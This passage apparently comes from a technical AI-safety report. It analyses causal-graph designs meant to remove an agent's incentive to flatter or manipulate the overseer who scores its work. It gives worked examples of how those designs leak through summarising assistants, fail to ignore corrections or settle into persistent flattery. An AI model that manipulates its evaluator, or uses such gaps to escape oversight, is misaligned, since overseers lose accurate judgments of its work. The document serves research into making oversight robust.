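Most of the designs above require their designers to supply a causal graph. To check it, the designers have to list every route by which the agent could affect the overseer's judgment, decide which variables stand for the overseer, and test both the arrows they drew and the ones they left out. Most of the effort should go to the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes that the effect is exactly zero whatever the agent does, while drawing one still allows the effect to be zero. The three assumptions about reward functions all assume that an effect is exactly zero in this way.

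### Listing the routes and choosing the variables

The graph for the running example has only one route through the overseer. An agent whose work a manager reviews every week would have several more:

- The agent decides what the manager reads, how long it is and what comes first.
- Other people and programs may stand between the work and the manager, such as an assistant who summarises it.
- The volume of work affects how tired the manager is.
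- Today's ratings may become training data for a model that predicts ratings, so influence on the manager can pay off months later.
- The manager's reading habits adapt to what the agent usually does.

A manager's reading habits are easy to leave out of a causal diagram because they don't depend on any single piece of work. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents whose decisions affect each other's utility, where the first agent's decision has no path to its own utility. The second agent adapts to the first agent's decision rule, so the rule still affects the first agent's utility. A manager who starts skimming because the agent's reports have always been sound is adapting in the same way, and a diagram of one week's work would not show the change.

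Kenton and colleagues also give advice on choosing variables. Each variable should matter either as a means of influence or in its own right, and the modeller should know how to measure it and how to set it. Its values should cover every case without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition.

The running example does not follow this advice well. The states "sober" and "charmed" don't cover an overseer who is tired, bored or afraid of the agent's owner. If the designers define "charmed" as "gives scores above 8", the arrow from the overseer's state to the score is no longer causal, because the two are linked by definition. Measuring the overseer's state is even harder. Farquhar and colleagues say the open difficulties for path-specific objectives include observing psychological states, such as beliefs, and deciding how to divide the world into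 variables.

Designers cut the path from the overseer to the score but keep the arrow from the agent's work to the overseer, because they need it to check for side effects. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) calls an agent's influence on a variable an "impact incentive", whether or not that influence is useful to the agent.

### Why past records cannot settle the question

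In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues show that designers can't infer the causal graph from records alone, however many they have. They compare two graphs of the same situation, one with an arrow from a variable X to utility and one without it. Both graphs give the same joint distribution over all the variables under every policy the agent could adopt, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X.

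The running example produces such a pair. The score depends on both the work and the overseer's state in model A, but only on the work in model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solid work, sober overseer | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering work, charmed overseer | 10 | 10 |
| Flattering work, sober overseer (never happens) | 3 | 10 |
| Solid work, charmed overseer (never happens) | 8 | 6 |

Suppose the agent flatters in a fraction p of cases. Both models then predict a charmed overseer and a score of 10 in that fraction of the records, and a sober overseer and a score of 6 in the rest. The records therefore can't distinguish the models, whatever the value of p and however large the sample. But the models imply different incentives. If we give the overseer the state that solid work would have produced, the score for flattering work falls from 10 to 3 in model A and stays at 10 in model B.

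If the designers wrongly adopt model B, they will conclude that the overseer simply likes this kind of work and that the agent has no incentive to influence the overseer. Even if they build a path-specific objective as a precaution, they will use model B to calculate the score an uninfluenced overseer would give. That score will be 10 for flattering work, so the agent will flatter.

A second pair of diagrams in the same appendix differs only in the direction of one arrow, and the joint distributions are again the same. But an optimal decision could depend on a particular variable in only one of the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. An overseer wants the agent to have this incentive for corrections, so drawing the arrow the wrong way could make a design look correctable when it isn't.

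To tell model A from model B, the designers need to see how an overseer scores flattering work that hasn't charmed them. This is difficult because reading the work is what charms people. The designers could warn the reader beforehand, delay the scoring by a week, or have an editor remove the compliments, but each of these might also change something else, such as how carefully the reader looks or what the work contains. A score of 3 from a warned reader is evidence for model A, but it could also mean that the warning made the reader harsh. Giving the same warning before solid work would help distinguish these explanations, since a harsh reader would mark that down too.

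### Changing how the world works and watching the agent adapt

Kenton and colleagues propose a more systematic test, which infers the graph from the agent's behaviour. They pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's decision rule.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If an experimenter changes that figure to 10%, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse starts going left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for utility to the mechanism for the decision. Changing how slippery the ice is can also change the mouse's choice.

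A further experiment shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to cheese. When the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse is, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. It would still adapt to a change in utility itself, since utility doesn't get its value from anything further downstream. Kenton and colleagues mark the arrows that remain after this kind of cut as terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

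To find the arrows, the experimenter fixes every variable except two, varies one of the two and checks whether the other responds. The running example has three variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, each under every setting of the other four. Adding one more variable and its mechanism raises the number to 56.

The procedure provably recovers the right graph, but only under demanding conditions. The experimenter must be able to replace each mechanism with any deterministic function, including the mechanism that turns the overseer's state into a score. The agent must learn of every change, respond optimally, and always break ties the same way. If the agent is a trained network, the team has to retrain it after each change until training converges. This is feasible in a simulator, but the resulting graph then describes a simulated overseer, and someone still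 has to show that the real one works the same way.

The choice of variables also affects the result. If the model omits the true utility but includes its parents, the procedure labels the parents as utilities. If the model of the running example omitted the score, the agent would appear to value a charmed overseer for its own sake. The procedure also fails when a human and a robot share a utility, as in the "assistance games" that some researchers propose as a basis for safe AI, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. If training had given an agent exactly the overseer's goals, the procedure could not distinguish the agent from the overseer.

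*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that, for almost all causal influence diagrams that meet its assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions are enough to identify the graph over everything upstream of utility. The proof works by varying the proportions of a mixture and finding where the optimal decision changes.

The same idea gives a test for the running example under ordinary reward. Experimenters can keep the overseer sober in a fraction q of episodes and retrain the agent for each value of q. In model A, flattery earns 3q + 10(1 − q) on average, which falls below the 6 for solid work once q passes 4/7, or about 57%. In model B, flattery earns 10 whatever q is, so the agent never switches to solid work. A switch shows that the overseer's state matters to the agent, and the value of q at which it happens shows how much, which the path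 test alone cannot show.

### When one diagram describes two different systems

A correct diagram can still be ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues return to the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Its diagram passes the path test but does not show where the click predictor came from. Suppose the team trained the predictor on past clicks, as is common. If people began to react differently to the posts they are shown, the click data would change, which would change the predictor and, in turn, the recommender's policy.

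By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this recommender is trying to influence its users, because its policy adapts to how they can be influenced. A predictor obtained another way might not have this problem, yet the ordinary diagram would look the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. Applying this to an overseer means checking whether each fitted component of the objective would have been different if the overseer had been easier to influence.

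### Parts without an incentive, and a whole that has one

Drawing the agent's boundary in the wrong place can also hide an incentive. The standard example is actor-critic learning, a common family of reinforcement learning methods in which an actor chooses an action and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility rises as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward.

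Neither the actor nor the critic appears to have a reason to influence the state, since the actor's only objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this as an objection to incentive analysis in 2019. A reasonable-looking diagram that treats the critic as the only agent shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, although the system as a whole plainly pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues answer that the diagram is wrong because the actor is an agent too. Applying the mechanism tests produces a diagram with two agents, but the single-agent path test was not designed for such diagrams. They also suggest a coarser diagram with one agent, in which the incentive reappears, but they do not show when this simplification is legitimate.

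Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give that argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a coarse model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding interventions on the two always lead to matching outcomes. They prove that a single agent maximising reward is a valid abstraction of the one-step actor-critic system.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Let the state be whether the overseer is charmed. Solid work charms the overseer 10% of the time, and flattering work 80% of the time. An overseer who isn't charmed approves with probability 0.2, and a charmed one with probability 0.9. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 for solid work and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for flattering work, so the actor flatters. Now suppose charmed overseers become suspicious and approve with probability 0.1. The predictions become 0.19 for solid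 work and 0.12 for flattering work, so the actor switches to solid work. The actor and critic together do what a single approval-maximiser would do, both before and after the change.

This matters for any product built from several models, because a team could test the writer, the summariser and the ranker separately, clear each one, and still miss the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the problem cannot arise if the components behind a variable in the coarse model never adjust to changes elsewhere and the coarse model preserves all the distinctions among that variable's inputs. The variable is then not an agent in any meaningful sense. Freezing every component would satisfy the first condition, but retraining even one of them on the overseer's approval would break it.

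Whether adaptive components form a single agent depends on how they adapt to one another. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents share a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. If each responds to the other's current choice, they can get stuck at a payoff of 1, which a single agent would never accept. If each expects the other to follow its lead, they behave like one agent and get 2. The framework describes where such systems settle, not how they learn, so it would not capture a pair of models that keep cycling between strategies during training.

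### An assistant who summarises the work

Suppose the designers have cut the route through the overseer's state, so that solid work scores 6 and flattering work scores 3. They did not know that an assistant summarises some of the work before the overseer sees it. Flattering work charms the assistant, who writes a glowing summary, and even an overseer unmoved by flattery then gives the work a high score. The true graph has a path from the work through the summary to the score, and the design leaves that path intact.

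A calculation shows whether this path is worth enough to change what the agent does. Let K be the value of manipulation, meaning the points that full influence adds to the 3 that flattery earns with a sober overseer. In the original example K is 7. Let λ be the leakage, the share of K that still reaches the objective after the design has cut the path. Flattery then scores 3 + λK, and it beats solid work when

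$$3+\lambda K>6,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda>\frac{3}{K}.$$

If the overseer relies on the assistant's summary in one case in ten, and the full gain comes through in those cases, the leakage is 10%.

| Value of manipulation (K) | Leakage above which flattery wins | Score for flattery at 10% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43% | 3.7 |
| 30 | 10% | 6.0 |
| 300 | 1% | 33.0 |

With the same assistant in all three cases, the design works at K = 7 despite a serious mistake in the graph. At K = 30, the same mistake means flattery does as well as solid work, and at K = 300 the design fails badly.

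Leakage can also come from the fitted predictors described above. If a team estimates the sober score for flattering work by averaging past ratings, and a share λ of them came from charmed overseers, the estimate is 3 + λK. Farquhar and colleagues describe another partial cut, a method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike that moves recommenders between separate groups of users so that no recommender benefits from changing users' tastes. The assignments repeat after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it.

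The summary contains information that the score should reflect, but it also conveys the assistant's enthusiasm. The designers therefore need two variables, one for the assistant's frame of mind and one for the text of the summary. They can then cut the arrow from the work to the assistant's frame of mind and keep the arrow from the work to the text. If they instead treated the whole summary as part of the overseer's state and held it at its default value, the overseer would score flattering work using a summary of some other work.

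### Does the value of manipulation grow with capability?

The table assumes that K grows as the agent becomes more capable, while the value of honest work stays the same. The first assumption is plausible, because a stronger agent can better predict what will persuade a particular person. The agent also needs only one channel where λK exceeds 3, so a graph that is right about nine channels out of ten may offer little protection.

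K can also grow because the agent works for longer, even if it gets no better at manipulation. In the running example, a charmed overseer scores solid work 8 instead of 6. If the charm lasts, one piece of flattery gains 7 points and each of the n pieces of solid work after it gains 2 more, so K = 7 + 2n. With 12 later pieces K is 31, and with 147 it is 301, though no individual score goes above 10.

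The second half of the assumption is easier to dispute, because a better agent may also earn more by honest work. The honest advantage is how much higher a sober overseer would score solid work than flattering work. Flattering work earns more when leakage exceeds the honest advantage divided by K. If K rises from 7 to 300 and the honest advantage rises in proportion, from 3 to about 129, this threshold stays at 43%. If the honest advantage rises only to 30, the threshold falls to 10%.

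Which of these happens probably depends on the task. The gap may grow as fast as K if there is plenty of room to do better and a sober overseer can recognise the improvement. It stops growing when honest work is already close to the best possible score, or when the overseer can no longer tell excellent work from good work. Overseers of very capable agents seem likely to run into either limit often, so it would be unwise to count on the gap growing.

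A cap on scores helps when only one score is at stake. On a scale that ends at 10, manipulation can add at most 7 points to work that deserves 3, so the threshold cannot fall below 43% while the honest advantage remains 3. The cap helps less when an agent's influence persists across many scores, as the sum above shows.

Designers can estimate leakage by making manipulation artificially valuable in a simulator. They raise K, the score that charmed overseers give to flattering work, retrain the agent under the incentive-removal design, and find the value at which it starts to flatter. With an honest advantage of 3, an agent that switches at K = 60 has a leakage of 5%. An agent that still does solid work at K = 300 has a leakage of at most 1%, provided it has learned about the higher payoff and is optimising well. The estimate covers only the channels in the simulator, so an assistant missing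 from both the graph and the simulator would go undetected.

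## Defining what the overseer would have judged without the agent's influence

An incentive-removal design scores work using a substitute for the overseer's actual state, but the phrase "without the agent's influence" doesn't specify which substitute to use. A manager who has spent six months reading an agent's reports would judge the next one differently without that experience. How differently depends on what the manager would have read instead: no reports, reports by a junior analyst, or duller reports by the same agent.

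Choosing which version of the overseer should do the judging is partly a value judgment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob scores exposure to them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. That looks like manipulation, but similar numbers could describe a student who dreads a course and is later glad to have taken it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal model alone may not determine which version of a person should judge.

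### Frozen states, drift rules and default policies

The easiest value to supply is a frozen one, usually the overseer's state at the start. This value is well defined if someone can measure the state before the agent affects it. Farquhar and colleagues treat freezing as a fallback for cases where the state would have changed little without the agent's influence.

Freezing the overseer's judgment at an earlier time can do harm if that judgment would have changed without the agent's influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie approves of at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them. Retraining the chatbot on his current views may not help, because the chatbot may already have prevented those views from changing.

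Scoring by a fixed standard doesn't stop the person from changing either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that scores everything by his present ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek, once he is a poet, scores each step at −10. His change of heart is a side effect, because the assistant gains nothing from it, but it is predictable.

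A drift rule allows for change by describing how the overseer's state tends to move from one step to the next, and the objective uses the state it predicts. Designers therefore need to know how overseers change when no agent is influencing them. If every manager in the records already works with an AI system, a rule fitted to those records will include the influence it should leave out.

With a default policy, designers do not have to write the rule by hand, because they can compute how the overseer would have changed under that policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, provided the designers can simulate the whole system well enough.

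In practice, "natural" drift often means drift under some default policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define it as what happens under inaction. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ideal user who can see all the available content and control how their preferences develop. Since no such user exists, the paper instead uses a recommender that picks content at random. Either default would still influence an overseer. For example, a manager who stops receiving reports may hire someone else to write them, and one who receives random reports will learn to ignore them.

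The recommender paper also tested whether a model can learn the drift from past data. It trained the model on data from simulated users who had interacted with a mixture of recommenders. The model predicted fairly accurately how preferences would move under the random recommender, which it had no data on.

Its estimates were worse for a recommender trained only to maximise long-run engagement. That system's true engagement score, measured by the preferences users would have had under the random recommender, was −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. For a recommender that was also penalised for shifting preferences, the true score was 4.57 and the estimate was 3.88. The model ranked the two correctly, but its larger error was to overestimate the score of the more manipulative system.

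Even with a perfect estimate of natural drift, an agent that serves the overseer as they would have been without its influence gets no credit for making them wiser. Carroll, Foote and colleagues regard this as a real loss for tutors and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the product's main purpose.

### Which corrections the agent ignores

Suppose three things happen to a manager over a few months. A new privacy law changes what the manager considers acceptable. The manager objects when the agent quotes customers by name, though the default policy would never have quoted anyone. The agent's friendly style also unintentionally charms the manager.

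| Default | New law | Objection to quoting customers | Accidental charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frozen at the start | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Drift rule, run from the start | Counts only if the rule predicted it | Ignored | Ignored |
| Default policy, run from the start | Counts if the simulation includes the law | Ignored | Ignored |
| State frozen afresh at each decision | Counts from the next decision | Counts from the next decision | Counts from the next decision |

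The objection to quoting customers is the kind of correction that Everitt and colleagues warn a counterfactual reward function can miss. Such corrections are also among the most valuable, because they concern something only this agent did.

The starting point of the counterfactual matters more here than the type of default. If it starts at the beginning of the deployment, the agent ignores everything its work has taught the overseer. If it restarts from the present at each decision, the agent takes into account how the overseer's judgment has already changed, whether through genuine objections to its work or because it accidentally charmed them. Farquhar and colleagues define all three of their defaults with a restart, and explain that a single start works badly over many steps because the counterfactual world drifts too far from the real one to be a useful guide.

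Restarting at each decision can turn a rare accident into persistent flattery. In the running example, suppose each piece of solid work has a 5% chance of charming the overseer by accident. Because the state is frozen afresh at each decision, one such accident is enough to start the agent flattering, which keeps the overseer charmed. The chance of this happening within 20 pieces of work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

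A drift rule can break this cycle. If charm normally wears off within a day, the rule predicts that the overseer will no longer be charmed when giving next week's score, so the agent returns to solid work. But the rule must not let the overseer's objections wear off too. The designers therefore need separate variables for the overseer's mood, which fades, and the overseer's instructions, which persist. If the agent accidentally misinforms the overseer, any instructions based on the mistake will also persist.

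### Taking the default from the agent's own policy

In 2016, Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed a method that needs no outside default. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and treats that same distribution as the source of the variable it should not influence. Let B be that variable, such as the overseer's state, and let C be the outcome, with utility U(C). If the agent's distribution is d, the value of switching to another distribution d′ is

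$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\,[U(C)],\qquad A\sim d,\;\; A'\sim d',\;\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

The action A sets the overseer's state, and a separately drawn action A′ produces all other effects. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ has a higher v_d(d′), meaning that d is a best response to the overseer that d itself produces. Such a d is a fixed point, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such d exists.

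The running example has three fixed points. If the agent flatters with probability p, the overseer is charmed with probability p. Solid work then scores 6(1 − p) + 8p = 6 + 2p on average, and flattery scores 3(1 − p) + 10p = 3 + 7p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, which is one fixed point. Always doing solid work (p = 0) is another, because solid work then scores 6 and flattery scores 3. Always flattering (p = 1) is the third, because flattery then scores 10 and solid work scores 8. An agent that starts below 60% flattery and moves towards whatever scores higher ends up always doing solid work, while one that starts above 60% ends up always flattering.

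The outcome therefore depends on the agent's habits when training begins. Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a default of this type. With these payoffs, decoupled approval has the same bad fixed point, because a charmed overseer would also prefer flattery when asked about an action the agent didn't take.

A coin-flip example shows a different fault. The agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which earns 2.5 on average.

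Under Taylor and Olah's objective, the button's state comes from a separate draw, so the button is pressed half the time regardless of the coin flip the agent has seen. The sensible policy scores 1.25 and making paperclips every time scores 1.5, so the agent makes paperclips even when it knows the button will stay unpressed. An agent with this fault would also ignore signs that its overseer was about to shut it down, so it wouldn't bring its work to a safe stopping point first.

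A counterfactual computed from a structural causal model avoids this because it keeps the random inputs that actually occurred. If a coin landed heads, it also lands heads under the default action, so the agent can respond to that result.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes using a separate, fixed distribution for the default action and updating on evidence. One reply objects that the default might not resemble what the agent actually does. If the default is to act at random, and people wouldn't shut down a random agent, the real agent is confident it won't be shut down and puts no effort into checking the button.

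A later reply describes a way to cheat. The agent enters a lottery and arranges for the button to be pressed unless it wins. It then reasons that if the button is unpressed, it must have won, and the objective doesn't count the arrangement as changing the chance of a press. This trick depends on treating the button's state as evidence about the lottery. Taylor and Olah's formula prevents this by using do(B), which sets the button from outside the system.

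### What unlimited experiments leave open

A precisely stated counterfactual may still have a value that no experiment can determine. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove when this happens. Suppose the experimenters can set any variables to any values and repeat every experiment as often as they like. They still cannot determine the effect of X on Y along chosen paths if there is some variable W, other than X, such that:

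- a kept path runs from X to W;
- a kept path runs from W to Y;
- a severed path also runs from W to Y.

They call W a "recanting witness", because it has to behave as if X had one value along one path and another value along the other. If no such variable exists, and each variable has its own independent random input, experiments determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues reverse the condition when they restate the theorem, making the effect unidentifiable when there is no such W, but their own example fits the original version.

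Avin and colleagues illustrate the result with the AIDS drug AZT. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly. Experiments can determine the effect of AZT with the painkiller route switched off, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They cannot determine its effect with the antibiotic route switched off, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. In the same patient, pneumonia would have to affect survival as if AZT had been given and affect antibiotic treatment as if it had not.

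The same structure arises when an agent's work affects an overseer's mood. In an invented example, an agent running a project chooses between a new plan and the default plan, each of which goes smoothly in half of all weeks. A smooth week puts the manager in a good mood, and a rough week in a bad one. The manager gives a score of 10 if the project went smoothly or their mood is good, and 0 otherwise, because a good mood would lead them to forgive a rough week. Either plan therefore earns 5 on average.

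To remove the incentive to influence the manager's mood, the designers keep the path from the project to the score and cut the path that runs through mood. The new plan now scores 10 in any week when it goes smoothly or the default plan would have. If every week suits exactly one of the two plans, the new plan always scores 10. If half the weeks are easy for both plans and the rest are hard for both, it averages 5. The team can run only one plan in any given week, so every experiment gives the same results in both cases. But if a cautious plan always scores 7, the agent should prefer the new plan in the first case and the cautious plan in the second.

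Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues generalize this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). They describe three layers of causal knowledge: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the lower layers do not determine the higher ones for almost all structural causal models. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist, such as a model in which one variable simply copies another, but a model of a human overseer is unlikely to be one.

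The theorem implies that experiments almost never settle every counterfactual, but they can settle some, and Avin and colleagues' test identifies which path-specific effects are among them. In the original flattery example, the severed path leaves directly from the agent's decision and no witness exists, so an experiment that could keep the flattery from affecting the overseer would reveal the 3.

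Greater capability doesn't remove this limit. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of data or computing time lets a reasoner confined to one layer answer questions from a higher one. To score the new plan, a more capable agent must make an assumption about the missing information, and two equally capable agents could make different assumptions.

### What simulators, assumptions and bounds recover

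A simulator can run both plans in the same simulated week, so the path-specific score has a definite value within the simulator. But that value depends on how the builders assumed the random inputs work, and they could not have tested that assumption through experiments on the real project.

| Assumption about the two plans | Weeks in which at least one would go smoothly | Score for the new plan |
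|---|---|---|
| The same weeks suit both | 50% | 5 |
| The outcomes are independent | 75% | 7.5 |
| Every week suits exactly one | 100% | 10 |

Farquhar and colleagues mention that designers can assume independence in simulated environments. Another common assumption is that units keep their rank, meaning the weeks that go best under one plan would also go best under the other. This assumption gives the 5 in the table. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that when nobody can test such an assumption, adopting it is a choice. In this example the choice determines whether the agent picks the cautious plan, so it belongs in the record of assumptions next to the causal graph.

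*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) lists several kinds of structure that can determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. The simplest is additive noise. If a manager gave a score of 7 where the model predicted 6, this assumption treats the extra 1 as noise from that day and adds the same 1 to the predicted score for any other work the manager might have judged then. This may be reasonable for a physical system with separate channels for the action and the disturbance. It is less convincing for a person, since a generous mood may raise the score of flattering work more than that of solid work.

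Avin and colleagues note that their result also doesn't apply to linear models, because the contributions of different paths add up. If the manager gave 5 points for a smooth week and 5 for a good mood, the new plan would score 5 no matter which weeks suited which plan. The running example isn't linear, because charm adds 2 points to solid work and 7 to flattery.

Experimenters can sometimes produce the counterfactual physically. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a result by Raghavan and Bareinboim on when this is possible. It depends on whether the experimenter can send different values of one variable to different mechanisms. For instance, a manager could receive the greeting from one draft and the analysis from another. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) likewise reformulates questions about causal pathways so that future randomised trials could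 test them. Its answers are closely related to those from nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness. In the project example, the experimenter would need to make the manager's mood respond to how the default plan would have gone that week, and nobody has that information.

Designers can bound the new plan's score without assuming anything about which weeks suit which plan. In this case, the score lies between 5 and 10. If the default plan went smoothly in 90% of weeks, then in 90% to 100% of weeks at least one plan would go smoothly. The new plan would then score between 9 and 10, so it would beat the cautious plan under every assumption about which weeks suit which plan. Designers can compute these ranges for each pair of actions the agent is likely to compare, and reserve their effort for the pairs whose ranges overlap.

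A wrong assumption here makes the agent's choices worse, including their side effects. It does not restore the agent's incentive to influence the overseer, as long as the agent still can't affect the value substituted for the overseer's state.

### A test with recommenders

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three defaults in a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. The service has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it samples some users, and a small neural network picks an article for each. Users who click become more loyal, meaning more likely to return. Users' preferences also shift slightly toward the type of article they saw, whether or not they clicked. Loyalty is part of the robust state, since a service may fairly earn it, and preferences are the delicate state.

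The incentive to shape preferences enters through selection. Twenty copies of the service run side by side, and every 10 steps the best-performing recommenders replace the worst. A recommender whose users have developed predictable tastes gets more clicks and more copies. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this selection so that it no longer depended on users' actual preferences. They tried three substitutes:

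- the users' initial preferences;
- the preferences users would have had under a recommender that picks at random;
- a drift rule under which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three slowed preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, and the default policy did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

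The choice of default may still matter despite the similar results. The simulated users never learn anything, change their minds for good reasons or object to what they see, so the experiment could not measure the harm of ignoring corrections.

The drift continued in all three versions. Preferences moved even under a random recommender, because users always become more interested in what they see. They moved faster under an accurate recommender than under a random one, since an accurate recommender shows people more of the same. This influence was a side effect of recommending accurately, and removing the incentive could not prevent it.

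### Stability

An incentive-removal design is therefore safe only if the overseer's state is stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making someone type a repository's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Similarly, stability protects the overseer from unintended influence but not from deliberate manipulation, so the design has to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate.

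Stability is a matter of degree, because any state that an agent could manipulate deliberately would also change if the agent took the same actions for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is most plausible for parts of a system that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, and for states that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. The judgment of a single overseer who reads one agent's work every day fits neither description well.

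The greatest danger is a side effect that accompanies good performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would find radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still choose that content. In the running example, suppose a sober overseer gives the plain version of solid work a 6 and a friendlier version a 6.5 because it is easier to read. The agent chooses the friendlier version, which usually also charms the overseer.

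Designers could forbid such side effects by requiring the overseer's state to develop exactly as it would have if the agent had done nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues found that in most of their examples this constraint left inaction as the only optimal policy.

They also propose a milder rule, under which every version of the person that the agent could bring about must rate the agent's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the agent looks for one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This rule still depends on the choice of default. If the default is inaction, which both versions of the overseer rate 0, the rule doesn't exclude flattery. The sober overseer gives solid work 6 and flattery 3, and the charmed overseer gives them 8 and 10, so both options pass and neither is better for both versions. If the default is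 solid work, the rule excludes flattery because the sober overseer's score falls from 6 to 3.

Teams can look for instability before they rely on a design. One way is to plant errors in the work of an agent that has no incentive to influence its overseer, and record each month what share the overseer catches. A falling rate shows that ordinary good work is enough to weaken the overseer's judgment. A steady rate is weaker evidence of stability, because the test covers only the behaviour the agent happened to show. Teams also need to repeat the test whenever the agent improves, because an overseer who rarely finds a genuine mistake has less reason to look for one.

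## Checking a world model that was learned from data

The people who build a simulator decide how its overseer behaves. Without a simulator, the agent has to learn from experience how the overseer responds, and predict how the overseer would have judged its work if it had not influenced them. Everitt and colleagues' condition for counterfactual reward functions also applies here. The mechanisms behind the overseer's judgments must be learnable, stable, and the same in the actual and the counterfactual world.

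Each requirement can fail separately. The mechanisms are not stable if a manager gradually learns to recognize flattery. They differ between the two worlds if the manager reads more carefully when no AI agent is involved. Learnability is the hardest of the three to check, because it can fail even when the agent predicts every real judgment correctly.

A learned world model doesn't have to capture everything about its environment. Which parts it captures depends on what is useful for prediction and decision-making, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Training a model to predict an overseer's real judgments does little to teach it how the overseer would have judged in a situation that never occurs.

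### The sword and the mace

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) used this problem to criticize the recommender that Carey and colleagues proposed, which predicts clicks from users' original opinions. Their example is a mobile game in which an algorithm chooses an opponent for each new player and earns whatever the player then spends. In one manipulative strategy, taken from a patent, the algorithm matches the newcomer with a better player who carries an expensive item. The newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the item and buys it.

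The incentive-removal version scores each match by what the player would have spent if their ranking of the items had not changed but everything else, including whatever they learned about the game from the match, had stayed the same.

Suppose first that the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. New players know that the two swords are equally good. Losing to either one teaches them that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes them overrate it. To score a match against the flashy sword, the algorithm has to predict what a player would buy after learning that swords are useful but still rating the two equally. Players who lost to the longsword are in this position, and they buy the longsword because it is cheaper. The algorithm therefore predicts the same sale for both opponents and scores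 the two matches equally, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy sword but may still choose it.

If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, players learn to use whichever weapon they lost to, so their skills and ranking change together.

| Skill learned | Ranking of the items | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace overrated | Mace |
| Mace | Original | Never observed |

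To score the mace match, the algorithm has to predict the missing entry in the table. If it has learned that purchases depend on the ranking, it predicts a longsword and the design works. If it has learned that purchases depend on skill, it predicts a mace and recommends the mace match, just as it would have under its original objective. Both models fit the data perfectly, and more data from the same two matches would not distinguish them.

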